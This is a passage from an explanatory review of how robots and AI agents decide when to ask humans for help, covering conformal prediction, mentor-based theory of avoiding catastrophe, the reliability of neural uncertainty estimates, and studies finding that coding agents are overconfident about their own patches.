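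A plan with several steps needs an adjustment, because each step changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues treat the whole plan as one case and use the lowest score the model gave to any correct step. If that step clears the cut-off, all the other correct steps do too, so the guarantee covers the whole plan.

### How often KnowNo asked

The researchers compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options in order of score until their combined score passes a threshold. They tuned the threshold so that both methods would plan equally well and differ mainly in how much help they asked for. A robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences, and a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen.

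| Task and method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Steps with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting food, simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting food, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo asked for help less often than the simpler method, but it still asked at least once in 92% of trials in the sorting task.

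When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the share of cases in which the system asked for help rose to 86%. Conformal prediction makes up for poor scores by keeping more options, so the guarantee still holds but a person has to help more often.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers the choice of plan but not its execution. The kitchen robot chose correctly in 87% of cases but completed the task in only 76%. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly and that the description given to the language model includes the relevant objects.

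The 85% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. With 400 calibration cases, there is about a 1% chance of drawing a set so unrepresentative that the true rate is below 81%. Ren and colleagues used a stricter cut-off to address this. To be 99% sure of a true rate of at least 85%, a user would take the 357th smallest result instead of the 341st, which is equivalent to permitting an error rate of about 11%.

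Even then, the rate is an average over cases. Suppose 80% of instructions are easy and 20% are hard. A system whose surviving options include the right one in every easy case but in only a quarter of the hard ones still reaches 85%. The cost rule requires the probability of error in each individual case, which conformal prediction doesn't supply.

The permitted error rate also ignores how harmful each error would be. KnowNo applies the same cut-off to a choice between two soft drinks as to a choice between a plastic and a metal bowl. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) proposes considering both harm and uncertainty in drug manufacturing. A software agent could draft a summary of a production fault by itself, but a person would confirm any severity rating that triggers a report to regulators. When uncertainty is high, the decision would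 go to a person even if the step is normally low-risk.

Finally, the guarantee no longer holds when the setting changes, so a household robot calibrated in one kitchen has no guarantee in another. The ranking argument assumes that the new case could have appeared anywhere among the calibration cases, a property called exchangeability. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this assumption is less plausible for systems that take a sequence of actions.

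### Asking less, and asking for the right kind of help

Most later work tries to reduce unnecessary questions or extend the guarantee from plans to actions. *Introspective Planning* (2024) reports a much lower rate of help requests on unambiguous instructions than KnowNo's at the same target success rates.

*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) repeatedly recalculates the cut-off while training the language model, and penalises the model when a wrong action survives the cut-off alongside the right one. It doesn't apply this penalty when the right action has not survived, so the model first learns to keep the right action and then to rule out wrong ones. In a simulated grid world with a 95% target, a small model trained this way needed help at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training. It completed 50% of missions without any help, up from 41%.

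They also tested the model, without recalibrating it, in a different grid world with traffic cones and cars in place of keys and boxes. It produced correct plans in 98% of 80 missions, still above the target. But the new grid was smaller and the model needed help less often there, so the missions were probably easier. The test is therefore little evidence that the guarantee would hold in a harder setting.

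*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses the gap between choosing a plan and carrying it out. In the paper, a robot arm generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes it in words. A model that handles both images and text then scores these descriptions and the option "none of the above". If only one movement passes the conformal cut-off, the robot carries it out. If several options pass, it asks what the person wants. If only "none of the above" passes, clarification would not help, so the robot asks the person to take the controls and later learns from the correction.

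Separating the two kinds of help matters because a spoken answer takes a moment, while steering an arm by hand takes effort and skill. With Yuan and colleagues' system, people had to intervene in 6% of steps in a cup-moving task, counting each question as one step. That compares with 10% when people watched the robot and stepped in as they saw fit, and 16% when disagreement between several networks triggered the request. Asking questions also raised the success rate on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points, though that is only three more successes in 20 trials. Their guarantee counts a justified request for help as a success, and it assumes that the descriptions of predicted outcomes are accurate.

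In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) calibrated when a simulated robot arm should ask for help, using whole tasks instead of individual choices. The arm uses recorded demonstrations as examples, and a predictor estimates how far each planned movement is from what an expert would do. The arm asks for help when the estimate passes a threshold, which the researchers chose by running complete tasks at many candidate values and counting the failures.

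Suppose a user allows a 20% failure rate and runs 200 tasks at each of ten thresholds for asking for help. A threshold with a true failure rate of exactly 20% would produce about 40 failures. Approving only thresholds with 25 or fewer failures gives 95% confidence that every approved threshold is within the limit. The system then uses the approved threshold at which it asks for help least often.

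With one of the three models tested, average success rose from 62.8% without help to 72.0% when the system asked for help at 49% of decision points. Asking equally often but at random moments gave 65.5%, so most of the gain came from asking at the right time. The system met its target in 11 of 12 settings and narrowly missed it in the other, but some targets were low. On long tasks, this model completed 42.7% against a target of 40%, while asking at two-thirds of decision points. The expert was another trained policy, so the experiments did not test how people would cope with so many requests.

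The robot stored the expert's corrections in its memory, and over several rounds it succeeded more often and asked for help less often. But each addition changes how the robot behaves, and a threshold chosen for the old behaviour may not suit the new one. Liu and colleagues therefore recalibrated on fresh tasks after each update. Any system that keeps learning has this problem, because its guarantee applies only to the calibrated version.

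### Why a small risk is not small enough

An error rate of 15%, or even 0.1%, is far too high when a single error is irreparable. If each decision has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of making 1,000 decisions without one is about 37%, and for 10,000 decisions it is about 1 in 22,000. The cost rule doesn't help much here, because if an error does unlimited harm, the limit D/C is zero and the system must always ask.

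Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied whether a system can do better than always asking, in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In each of T rounds, their agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Liaw and Plaut's agent, described earlier, could only act or abstain. The payoff in a round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was.

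The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round minus the agent's chance. Researchers usually want the average regret per round to approach zero, which allows the total to grow without limit. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows, and the agent to ask for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

The agent can learn from the mentor's answers because of an assumption called "local generalization", which is a limit like the one in Liaw and Plaut's model. Under this assumption, copying the mentor's action from a similar situation changes the payoff by at most L times the distance between the two situations.

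Even with this assumption, any agent that asks in a shrinking share of rounds will, in the worst case, almost certainly cause a catastrophe as T grows. This holds even if the mentor would never cause one. The proof divides the possible inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into many small sections. There are two actions, and a separate coin toss decides which is safe in each section. An answer about one section is therefore no evidence about any other, so the agent has to guess in any section where it hasn't asked.

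For example, suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, the agent asks for help 1,000 times, and L is 1. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Local generalization limits the chance that a wrong guess causes a catastrophe to 1 in 20,000 at worst and 1 in 40,000 on average. But the chance of getting through all the wrong guesses without a catastrophe is only about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000. An agent that considered the risk of each decision separately would probably still have made every one of these guesses without asking for help.

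### When an agent can stop asking

The mentor in this example is too erratic for anyone to learn the pattern from a few answers. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that would be simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless.

One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which policies in the class can assign actions in every possible combination. If a mentor always gives a drug above some temperature and never below it, the VC dimension is 1, and a few answers narrow down the cut-off. In the coin-toss construction, the VC dimension equals the number of sections and grows without limit. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are not too concentrated in any small region. If an adversary can choose the inputs freely, the proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter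 measure.

The agent gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor in randomly chosen rounds, and lowers the weights of policies that gave a different answer from the mentor's. This limits how many mistakes it makes. Before acting, it also checks whether the mentor has chosen the same action for a nearby input, and asks the mentor if not. Because of local generalization, this check limits how much harm any one mistake can do.

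The proof multiplies the limit on the number of mistakes by the limit on the risk each one adds. Suppose one number describes each situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million rounds would produce about 100 mistakes, each adding at most 1 in 10,000 to the risk of catastrophe, for a total of about 1%. A billion rounds would produce about 1,000 mistakes, each adding at most 1 in a million, for a total of about 0.1%. The total risk falls despite the additional mistakes because the agent uses a stricter standard of familiarity when it has more rounds ahead. It still asks for help in a smaller share of rounds, about 3% instead of 10%.

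Actions in this model have no lasting consequences apart from catastrophe, since the agent and the mentor are compared on the same inputs. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to settings where actions determine which situations come next, no one resets the agent, and the agent also has to earn reward. If the agent made a choice that left it with low reward forever, it would look perfect compared with a mentor in the same position. The paper therefore runs the mentor separately from the same starting point and compares their total rewards.

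The same kind of agent succeeds on this test. Its shortfall is the loss from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the same situations, plus the loss from ending up in worse situations. If the agent acts only when the situation is familiar, each mistake changes the probabilities of what happens next only slightly. Ending up in a worse situation can lose the agent at most the reward from all T rounds, so the total shortfall is at most about T times the quantity that approaches zero in the earlier result. The average shortfall per round therefore approaches zero, and so does the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help.

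### What the mentor and the agent must be able to do

In both papers, the agent learns to be about as safe as its mentor, but no safer. The mentor can make mistakes, but if the mentor would eventually cause a catastrophe, the agent learns to do so too. The 2024 paper suggests that it may be better not to build a high-stakes application if no one can provide a mentor who is almost always safe. The mentor must also follow a fixed policy and answer before the agent has to act. A surgeon supervising a robot might be able to do this, but a driver who has been reading for an hour might not.

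The agent must recognise unfamiliar situations without error, which Plaut and colleagues acknowledge remains a major open problem. Their example is two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, the two would still be nearly identical under a measure based on width alone, and the agent might copy the wrong decision. The next section looks at how well neural networks recognise unfamiliar situations.

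The agent also asks for too much help when situations are complex. In the 2025 result, the share of rounds in which it asks shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. With n = 1, the share is about 3% after a million rounds. With n = 10, it is about 53%, and reaching 10% would take 10²² rounds. The share is this high partly because the agent starts with no data and learns only from the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

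Their model also doesn't let the agent learn from its own minor mishaps, which a robot that learns from slow collisions has to do. They observe that people may learn this way, for example by being more careful about food after serious but non-fatal food poisoning.

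## Do neural networks know when they are likely to be wrong?

The agent in Plaut and colleagues' proofs never mistakes an unfamiliar situation for a familiar one. A real gate has to rely on a neural network's uncertainty estimates, which are much less dependable. These estimates work moderately well for a trained network in familiar conditions. They are worst for a new network or in new conditions, which is when a cautious strategy most depends on them.

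### How researchers test uncertainty estimates

Expected calibration error measures how far a system's confidence is from its success rate. Researchers group predictions with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct predictions in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have 90% confidence and 48 of them are right. That is 80% accuracy, so the gap is 0.1. The other 40 have 60% confidence and 24 are right, so their gap is zero. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

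AUROC, also called the C-statistic, is here the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success, counting ties as half. A value below 0.5 means that failures tend to have lower uncertainty scores than successes.

The measure closest to how a gate works is the error rate when the system acts on only a given share of cases. Researchers sort the cases by confidence, let the system act on the most confident half, for example, and count the errors in that half.

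Suppose a network classifies 50 clear images and 50 blurry ones, and gets 49 of the clear ones and 31 of the blurry ones right. The table compares three ways of assigning confidence to these predictions.

| Confidence | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Error rate when acting on half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every image | 0 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 99% for clear, 90% for blurry | 0.145 | 0.78 | 2% |
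| 98% for clear, 62% for blurry | 0 | 0.78 | 2% |

Like the robot that reported 80% before every attempt, the constant score doesn't help in choosing cases. The calibration measure doesn't penalize this, a weakness that *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) also points out. The second score is badly calibrated, but a gate that acts on the most confident half of cases works as well with it as with the third. A gate that acts whenever confidence is above 85% would fail with the second score, because every blurry image would pass.

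Engineers often improve a network's calibration with temperature scaling, which divides its raw outputs by one number chosen on held-out data. This can lower confidence that is too high, but it changes how cases rank by confidence very little. *UAT-LITE* (2026) found that, on text unlike the training data, temperature scaling reliably reduced calibration error but was not always best for selecting cases with a fixed confidence threshold, partly because it squeezed the scores together and so fewer cases passed a high threshold.

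### When a confidence gate works

*Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026) tested gates on networks that recognise what a person is doing from a sequence of sensor data.

| Dataset | Activities | Test examples | Accuracy of the full network | Accuracy needed for a reliable ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTEA | 20 | 1,954 | 46% | about 33% |
| EGO4D | 7 | 1,875 | 63.5% | about 58% |
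| iAssist | 8 | 6,514 | 96.5% | about 70% |

Gaus and colleagues found the figures in the last column by training the same network on between 5% and 70% of the training data, three times at each size, and measuring the rank correlation between uncertainty and error. This correlation is positive when wrong answers tend to have higher uncertainty. They called the ranking reliable at the lowest accuracy where the correlation was clearly positive in all three runs and similar across them. Below that accuracy, the correlation was weak and varied from run to run. The accuracy needed differs so much between datasets that a designer cannot use the figure from one task for another.

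One study compared seven uncertainty estimators. Four were simple formulas applied to the network's output probabilities, such as the margin between the two most likely answers. Two used dropout with 30 passes, and one used an ensemble of three networks. On EGO4D, all seven had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.67. When thresholds were set so that each method acted on the same share of cases, the other six made the same decision as the simplest formula at least 97.8% of the time.

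The choice of threshold mattered far more than the choice of formula. Acting only on the most confident 10% of EGO4D cases cut the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%, while replacing one simple formula with another changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. But if an error is 20 times as bad as asking for help, acting is better than asking only when the error rate is below 5%. At 19.9%, the system would do better to ask about every case than to act on even this most confident tenth.

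Gaus and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a robot had to go left, straight or right through a narrow passage. As they loosened the threshold, the collision rate rose from 0.072 to 0.352 and the average cost from 1.52 to 3.73. When the robot acted in about 40% of cases, the four estimators they compared produced almost the same collision rate. Collisions increased substantially when the uncertain robot's fallback was to drive straight ahead instead of waiting.

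The collision rates are not estimates for a real robot. The simulation used an arbitrary numerical rule to map the seven EGO4D activities to three directions, so unrelated activities could share a direction and a wrong label could still produce the right direction. Waiting carried a fixed penalty, and one mistake could not lead to another. Some of the rise in collisions is inevitable because a robot that acts more often has more chances to collide. The simulation still supports the narrower claim that the threshold matters more than the estimator.

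Reaching the accuracy level for a reliable ranking does not guarantee a useful gate. GTEA's full network was well above its level, but when the researchers removed half the frames from its test sequences, gating left the error rate at 56%, even though the rank correlation was still 0.278. Gaus and colleagues suggest that the differences in confidence were too small for the threshold to separate good predictions from bad ones.

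Activities that the network had never seen were even harder to detect. Gaus and colleagues left a random fifth of the activities out of training and checked whether uncertainty was higher for these than for familiar ones. The AUROC was 0.49 on iAssist, 0.42 on GTEA and 0.35 on EGO4D. On EGO4D, the network's average confidence was 73.8% for new activities and 66.3% for familiar ones. New activities often looked like ones in the training data, so the network confidently gave them the nearest familiar label. When the researchers left out EGO4D's rarest activities instead, the AUROC rose to 0.67.

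### Why estimates are worst early in learning

In theory, a system with little data should have high epistemic uncertainty. Kendall and Gal found this pattern in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017). Their estimates of epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew and were higher for images very different from the training images. If this pattern always held, a robot would start cautiously and speed up as it learned, without anyone setting a schedule.

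In some of their experiments, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that estimated epistemic uncertainty rose with more training data, when it should have fallen. They trained ensembles of ten networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Above about 1,000 training images, the networks in an ensemble disagreed less as the training set grew, as expected. Below that number, they disagreed more as it grew. In the smallest training sets, uncertainty was also about the same for right and wrong answers, so a gate could not use it to tell them apart.

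The estimates were also misleading about unfamiliar images. Large networks trained on little data had lower epistemic uncertainty for photographs of house numbers, which were not in any of the ten categories, than for ordinary test photographs. The AUROC for detecting the house numbers was below 0.5. Fellaji and Pennerath do not yet know why this happens.

Part of the explanation may be that networks can make the same mistake. In *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025), an ensemble was trained to fit a curve that oscillated rapidly in one region, where the data had almost no noise. All the networks fitted a similar, overly smooth line there. Because they agreed, the estimated epistemic uncertainty was low, and the method attributed the remaining error to noise. An engineer who trusted this result would wrongly conclude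 that more data could not help in that region, although it would help most there.

The same problem could affect Kahn and colleagues' collision predictor, because bootstrapping cannot reveal an error that all the networks make. If five networks all put the chance of a collision near 10% when it is really 60%, the standard deviation of their predictions is tiny and the robot does not slow down.

Other tests also found that uncertainty estimates were poor when training data was scarce. *Exploring the Limits of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Low-Shot Settings* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) compared seven methods of estimating uncertainty on small images and found most miscalibrated when the training set was small. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 pretrained image models on satellite and aerial pictures, training a small classifier on top of each. Calibration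 was worst when the classifiers had the least data. The models that were best calibrated with 1% of the data were often not the best with 75% (a rank correlation of 0.28), so an early comparison is a poor guide to which models will be reliable later.

*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can be better calibrated earlier in training, meaning after fewer passes through a full training set, not after seeing less data. On CIFAR-10, one network was better calibrated after 60 passes than after 200, because later training made it overconfident while improving accuracy only slightly. Calibration was worst after 40 passes, the earliest of the three stages illustrated. Fine-tuning language models on multiple-choice questions produced similar overconfidence. Overtraining can therefore damage a good uncertainty estimate, but these results are no reason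 to trust a system that has seen few examples.

### Fixing the first limits in advance

Engineers can avoid the problem by choosing the early limits without using the system's confidence and loosening them only when test results justify it. For gates, Gaus and colleagues similarly recommend first showing that a network is accurate enough for its uncertainty to rank errors, and then choosing a threshold. Where engineers cannot check this, the robot should use a conservative fallback.

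A fixed speed limit is the better policy at the start, because a bad estimate cannot loosen it. However, it also slows the robot where it could safely go faster, as a large constant penalty did to Kahn and colleagues' drone. This matters less if the limit is temporary.

Deciding when to start relying on the network's confidence is harder. Engineers have to compare that confidence with actual outcomes, including both failures and successes. With only 10 of each, an uninformative score still has about a one-in-ten chance of reaching an AUROC of 0.67, as good as the best estimator on EGO4D. With 100 of each, it would almost never score that high.

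A robot under tight limits may take a long time to fail 100 times, and each failure has to be harmless enough to justify allowing it. Simulated failures can substitute for real ones only if the network's confidence behaves the same way in simulation. The comparison also applies only to the network and conditions that engineers tested. A fixed limit therefore gives engineers time to gather evidence about the confidence score, but the score may never be good enough.

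### Evidential deep learning

Evidential deep learning trains a single network to output its epistemic uncertainty directly, without comparing several outputs. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) cites as an advantage that the method takes little computation, since it needs only one pass through the network. This would suit a robot that has to choose a movement many times a second.

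An ordinary collision predictor outputs one probability, such as 10%, while an evidential one outputs two numbers, α and β, which describe a distribution over possible probabilities. α and β work roughly like counts of imagined past collisions and safe runs. With α = 1 and β = 9, the average is 10% and the standard deviation is about 9 percentage points. With α = 10 and β = 90, the average is still 10%, but the standard deviation is about 3 points, as if the network had ten times as much evidence.

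The training data record whether a collision happened, but not how much evidence the network ought to have. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, analysed the two main ways of training these networks. The first scores only the average prediction, so it cannot distinguish the two distributions above, which both predict 10%. Repeated training on the same data can therefore produce very different uncertainties. The second averages the score over the whole distribution. This rewards putting all the weight on a single probability, which makes epistemic uncertainty disappear even when data are scarce.

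Engineers add a penalty for too little uncertainty and choose its strength. Jürgens and colleagues show that this strength fixes the total uncertainty across the training examples. Doubling or halving the penalty therefore changes the network's epistemic uncertainty even though its knowledge stays the same.

To find out how large the uncertainty should be, they trained an ordinary network on each of 100 fresh datasets of the same size and measured how much its predictions varied. They compared this variation with the evidential networks' uncertainty for training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples. The two differed substantially at every size, especially in regions without data, and none of the penalty strengths they tried fixed this.

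They conclude that evidential uncertainty is relative. It may correctly show that one situation is less familiar than another, but a standard deviation of 9 points has no fixed meaning. A system could still use it to select the most uncertain tenth of cases and request help with those. But if a robot halved its speed whenever the standard deviation exceeded 5 points, when it slowed down would depend mainly on a training setting.

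In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) similarly conclude that when these methods do well on practical tasks, it is despite poor uncertainty estimates. More recent results from *probly*, by Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), also cast doubt on the methods' relative ranking. In a benchmark on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, two evidential methods were consistently worse than a single ordinary network at choosing which predictions to reject, and were among the worst at detecting unfamiliar images.

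### Epistemic calibration

Ordinary calibration tests a system's average prediction but not its epistemic uncertainty. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposed a test of epistemic uncertainty called epistemic calibration. The test groups together all the cases that receive the same set of predictions from an ensemble's members. Within each group, the variance of the predictions should equal their average squared distance from the frequency with which the event happens.

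Suppose two networks estimate the probability of a collision as 0.2 and 0.4, so the mean is 0.3 and the variance is 0.01. If 30% of such cases end in a collision, each network is off by 0.1 and the average squared error is also 0.01, so the ensemble passes because its variance matches its error. If 60% do, the errors are 0.4 and 0.2 and the average squared error is 0.10, ten times the variance, so the networks' disagreement greatly understates their error.

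To apply this to real data, Hoarau groups cases with similar sets of predictions and averages the difference between the two quantities across the groups. This average is the expected epistemic calibration error. On artificial data with two overlapping classes, a Bayesian logistic regression, which separates classes with a straight line, was almost perfectly calibrated by this measure. On CIFAR-10, it was one of the worst of the methods designed to provide such a variance, because a straight line fits those images badly. Random forests were the worst of these methods on CIFAR-10, while dropout and a closely related method did well.

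The results also support the concern about early learning. On the artificial data, a random forest's epistemic calibration error fell from 0.07 with 10 training examples to about 0.007 with more than 50. This was an easy problem, so a robot with a camera would probably need far more data for a similar improvement.

The test does not check whether the variance is the right size. The average squared error always equals the variance plus the squared gap between the mean prediction and the true frequency, so the test in effect checks only that the mean is right in each group. In the example, two networks that predicted 0% and 60% would also pass if 30% of cases ended in a collision, although their variance is nine times as large.

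Hoarau proves that in a system that passes perfectly, the variance contains no information about the outcome beyond what the mean provides. A robot that slows down when its networks disagree, like Kahn and colleagues' drone, would then predict collisions no better than one that used the mean alone. Disagreement improves predictions only where the mean is wrong. It is reasonable to expect such errors early in learning, but this has to be tested.

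Hofman and colleagues tested whether the variance shows where more data would help by letting networks choose which examples people should label next. On two tabular datasets, most of the uncertainty methods did not beat choosing at random, and total uncertainty was a better guide than epistemic uncertainty. Ensembles did well on CIFAR-10, mostly because they made better predictions to begin with.

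Hoarau's test covers only questions with two answers. The number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of networks, so many groups may contain no cases. The test also requires recorded outcomes, so engineers cannot use it to check a system that has not yet done anything.

### Uncertainty in changed conditions

Even good uncertainty estimates can become unreliable under distribution shift. Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of methods under such shifts, using images, text and online advertising data. They distorted the images in 16 ways, at five strengths each. As the distortion increased, accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates fell for every method. Good calibration on ordinary test data usually did not carry over to shifted data. In a separate test, most of their digit classifiers were highly confident about images that were not digits.

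Ensembles performed best overall, and five networks were enough to get most of the benefit. Temperature scaling worked on ordinary test images but much less well on distorted ones, because engineers had chosen its single parameter using undistorted data. These networks were from 2019, and one might have expected larger models pretrained on far more data to do better.

Lehmann and colleagues tested the 16 recent models on pictures with added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur. On clean pictures, average accuracy was 84% and calibration error was below 0.04. Accuracy fell to 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under the heaviest cloud, with calibration errors between 0.32 and 0.82. Nearly all the models became overconfident. Heavy cloud may leave little to recognise, but a well-calibrated model would then have low confidence.

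A gate could not compensate for this. On clean pictures, rejecting the least confident 10% of predictions made the rest more accurate. As the distortion increased, this gain shrank to zero, and for a few models it became slightly negative. Many of the wrong predictions had high confidence, so the system would still act on them.

Standard fixes did not solve the problem. For models pretrained on satellite or aerial images, the calibration error under moderate cloud was 0.403 with temperature scaling and 0.400 without it. Ensembles of five classifiers helped somewhat, but for one model they made calibration worse under the heaviest cloud. Replacing the classifier with a Gaussian process, which gives a probability distribution over possible functions, roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images. The study used artificial distortions. It also did not retrain the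 underlying models, and full retraining might give different results.

Gaus and colleagues' networks were less affected by a milder change. Removing half the frames from the EGO4D sequences reduced accuracy only to 60.8% and left the rank correlation at about 0.30. The researchers also report that gating reduced the error rate on these sequences to 11.5%. The stable rank correlation is the more reliable finding, because the 11.5% is hard to reconcile with the 19.9% error rate for the most confident tenth of the undamaged sequences.

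The choice of estimator matters more for detecting unfamiliar inputs than for ranking errors on familiar ones. In Hofman and colleagues' benchmark, a single ordinary network was highly competitive at choosing which ImageNet predictions to reject, but ensembles and several other methods clearly beat it at detecting images from other collections, such as close-up photographs of textures. Those images differed greatly from the training data, whereas the new activities on which Gaus and colleagues' networks failed closely resembled familiar ones.

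Lehmann and colleagues suggest using a network's internal activations, instead of its confidence, to look for unfamiliar inputs. One such method measures how far a new input's activations are from those of the nearest training examples. This resembles the distance check that Plaut and colleagues' agent makes before acting, and it has the weakness shown in their X-ray example.

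## Can AI agents predict their own failures?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by using tools. A coding agent might read files, change some of them, run tests and repeat until it decides it has finished. Unlike the classifiers in the previous section, whose confidence covered one answer at a time, an agent needs a confidence estimate that covers a whole sequence of actions, many of which it has not yet taken.

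Small risks add up over a sequence of steps, as they did for Plaut and colleagues' agent. But many errors don't cause the task to fail, because the agent corrects them or reaches the same result another way. An agent could therefore judge each step accurately and still predict poorly whether it will finish the task.

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate is to ask the model for a number. Researchers can also calculate one from the probabilities the model assigns to the words it writes, from how much repeated attempts differ, or from the network's internal activations. Developers could use an estimate made before the task to decide whether the agent should try it, one made during the task to stop a run that is going wrong, and one made afterwards to decide whether a person should check the result.

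### How confident coding agents are

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates made at all three points. The study used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems whose solutions change about 107 lines of code on average. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read the code but not run it. Before the attempt, it saw only the problem and the existing code. Afterwards, it also saw the patch, the first agent's proposed change to the code.

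| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the task | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the task | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the task, when told to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Every average estimate was far too high. When Gemini estimated a nearly 100% chance that a patch would work, the patch worked only about 20% of the time, so a gate that accepted patches at 95% confidence would have let many failures through.

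The estimates also separated successes from failures poorly. Those made after the task had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.58, little better than chance. Estimates made before the task did slightly better for all three models, at 0.53 to 0.64, although the estimator had less information. These figures are very uncertain because there were so few successes. For GPT, the 95% interval was 0.50 to 0.75 before the task and 0.46 to 0.70 after it, so the difference could be due to chance.

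Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one task, the estimated chance of success was 45% beforehand, because the agent would have to know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

Asking several models would not have solved the problem. Before the task, all three predicted the same outcome in 87% of cases, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

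### Falling confidence during a run

Kaddour and colleagues asked agents for estimates during their runs and found that confidence fell over time. Between the first and third quarters of a run, Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% to 17%, GPT's from 67% to 47% and Gemini's from 87% to 67%.

Confidence fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, so the drop was a weak warning of failure. Average confidence in the two groups stayed within 5 percentage points throughout. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in successful runs, by 46 points compared with 38. Stopping every run in which confidence dropped sharply would probably have ended many of Claude's successes. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but it had only 22 successes.

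Claude's calibration error improved from 0.31 to 0.21 during the run, but its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. Its average estimate moved closer to the true success rate, while its individual estimates became less useful for distinguishing successful runs from failed ones.

### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

The most successful fix that Kaddour and colleagues tried was to tell the reviewer to look for bugs instead of checking whether the patch was correct. In one task where the patch failed, the ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that another function would still leave the new field out of the output, and gave it 25%.

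Across all tasks, calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. But lowering an overconfident model's estimates improves its calibration even if they get no better at separating good patches from bad ones. Suppose an overconfident reviewer gives every patch an 80% chance of being correct. New instructions that lower every estimate to 60% would improve calibration, but nobody could tell from the estimates which patches to check. The estimates would become useful for choosing if the instructions lowered them to 75% for good patches and 45% for bad ones.

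GPT's estimates fell almost uniformly, by 11 points for patches that worked and 12 for patches that failed, and its AUROC did not improve. Applying Platt scaling to GPT's original estimates, which fits a curve from stated confidence to observed success rates, gave much better calibration. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on working patches and 16 on failed ones, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. Gemini's fell by 5 and 18 points, and its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57. Both gains suggest better discrimination, but neither is statistically significant, and the interval for Claude's 0.64 runs from 0.51 to 0.76.

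Looking for bugs also cost more than twice as much per task, and the reviewer still estimated at least a 70% chance of success for 45% of the failed patches, down from 72% without the bug search.

### Warnings that come too late

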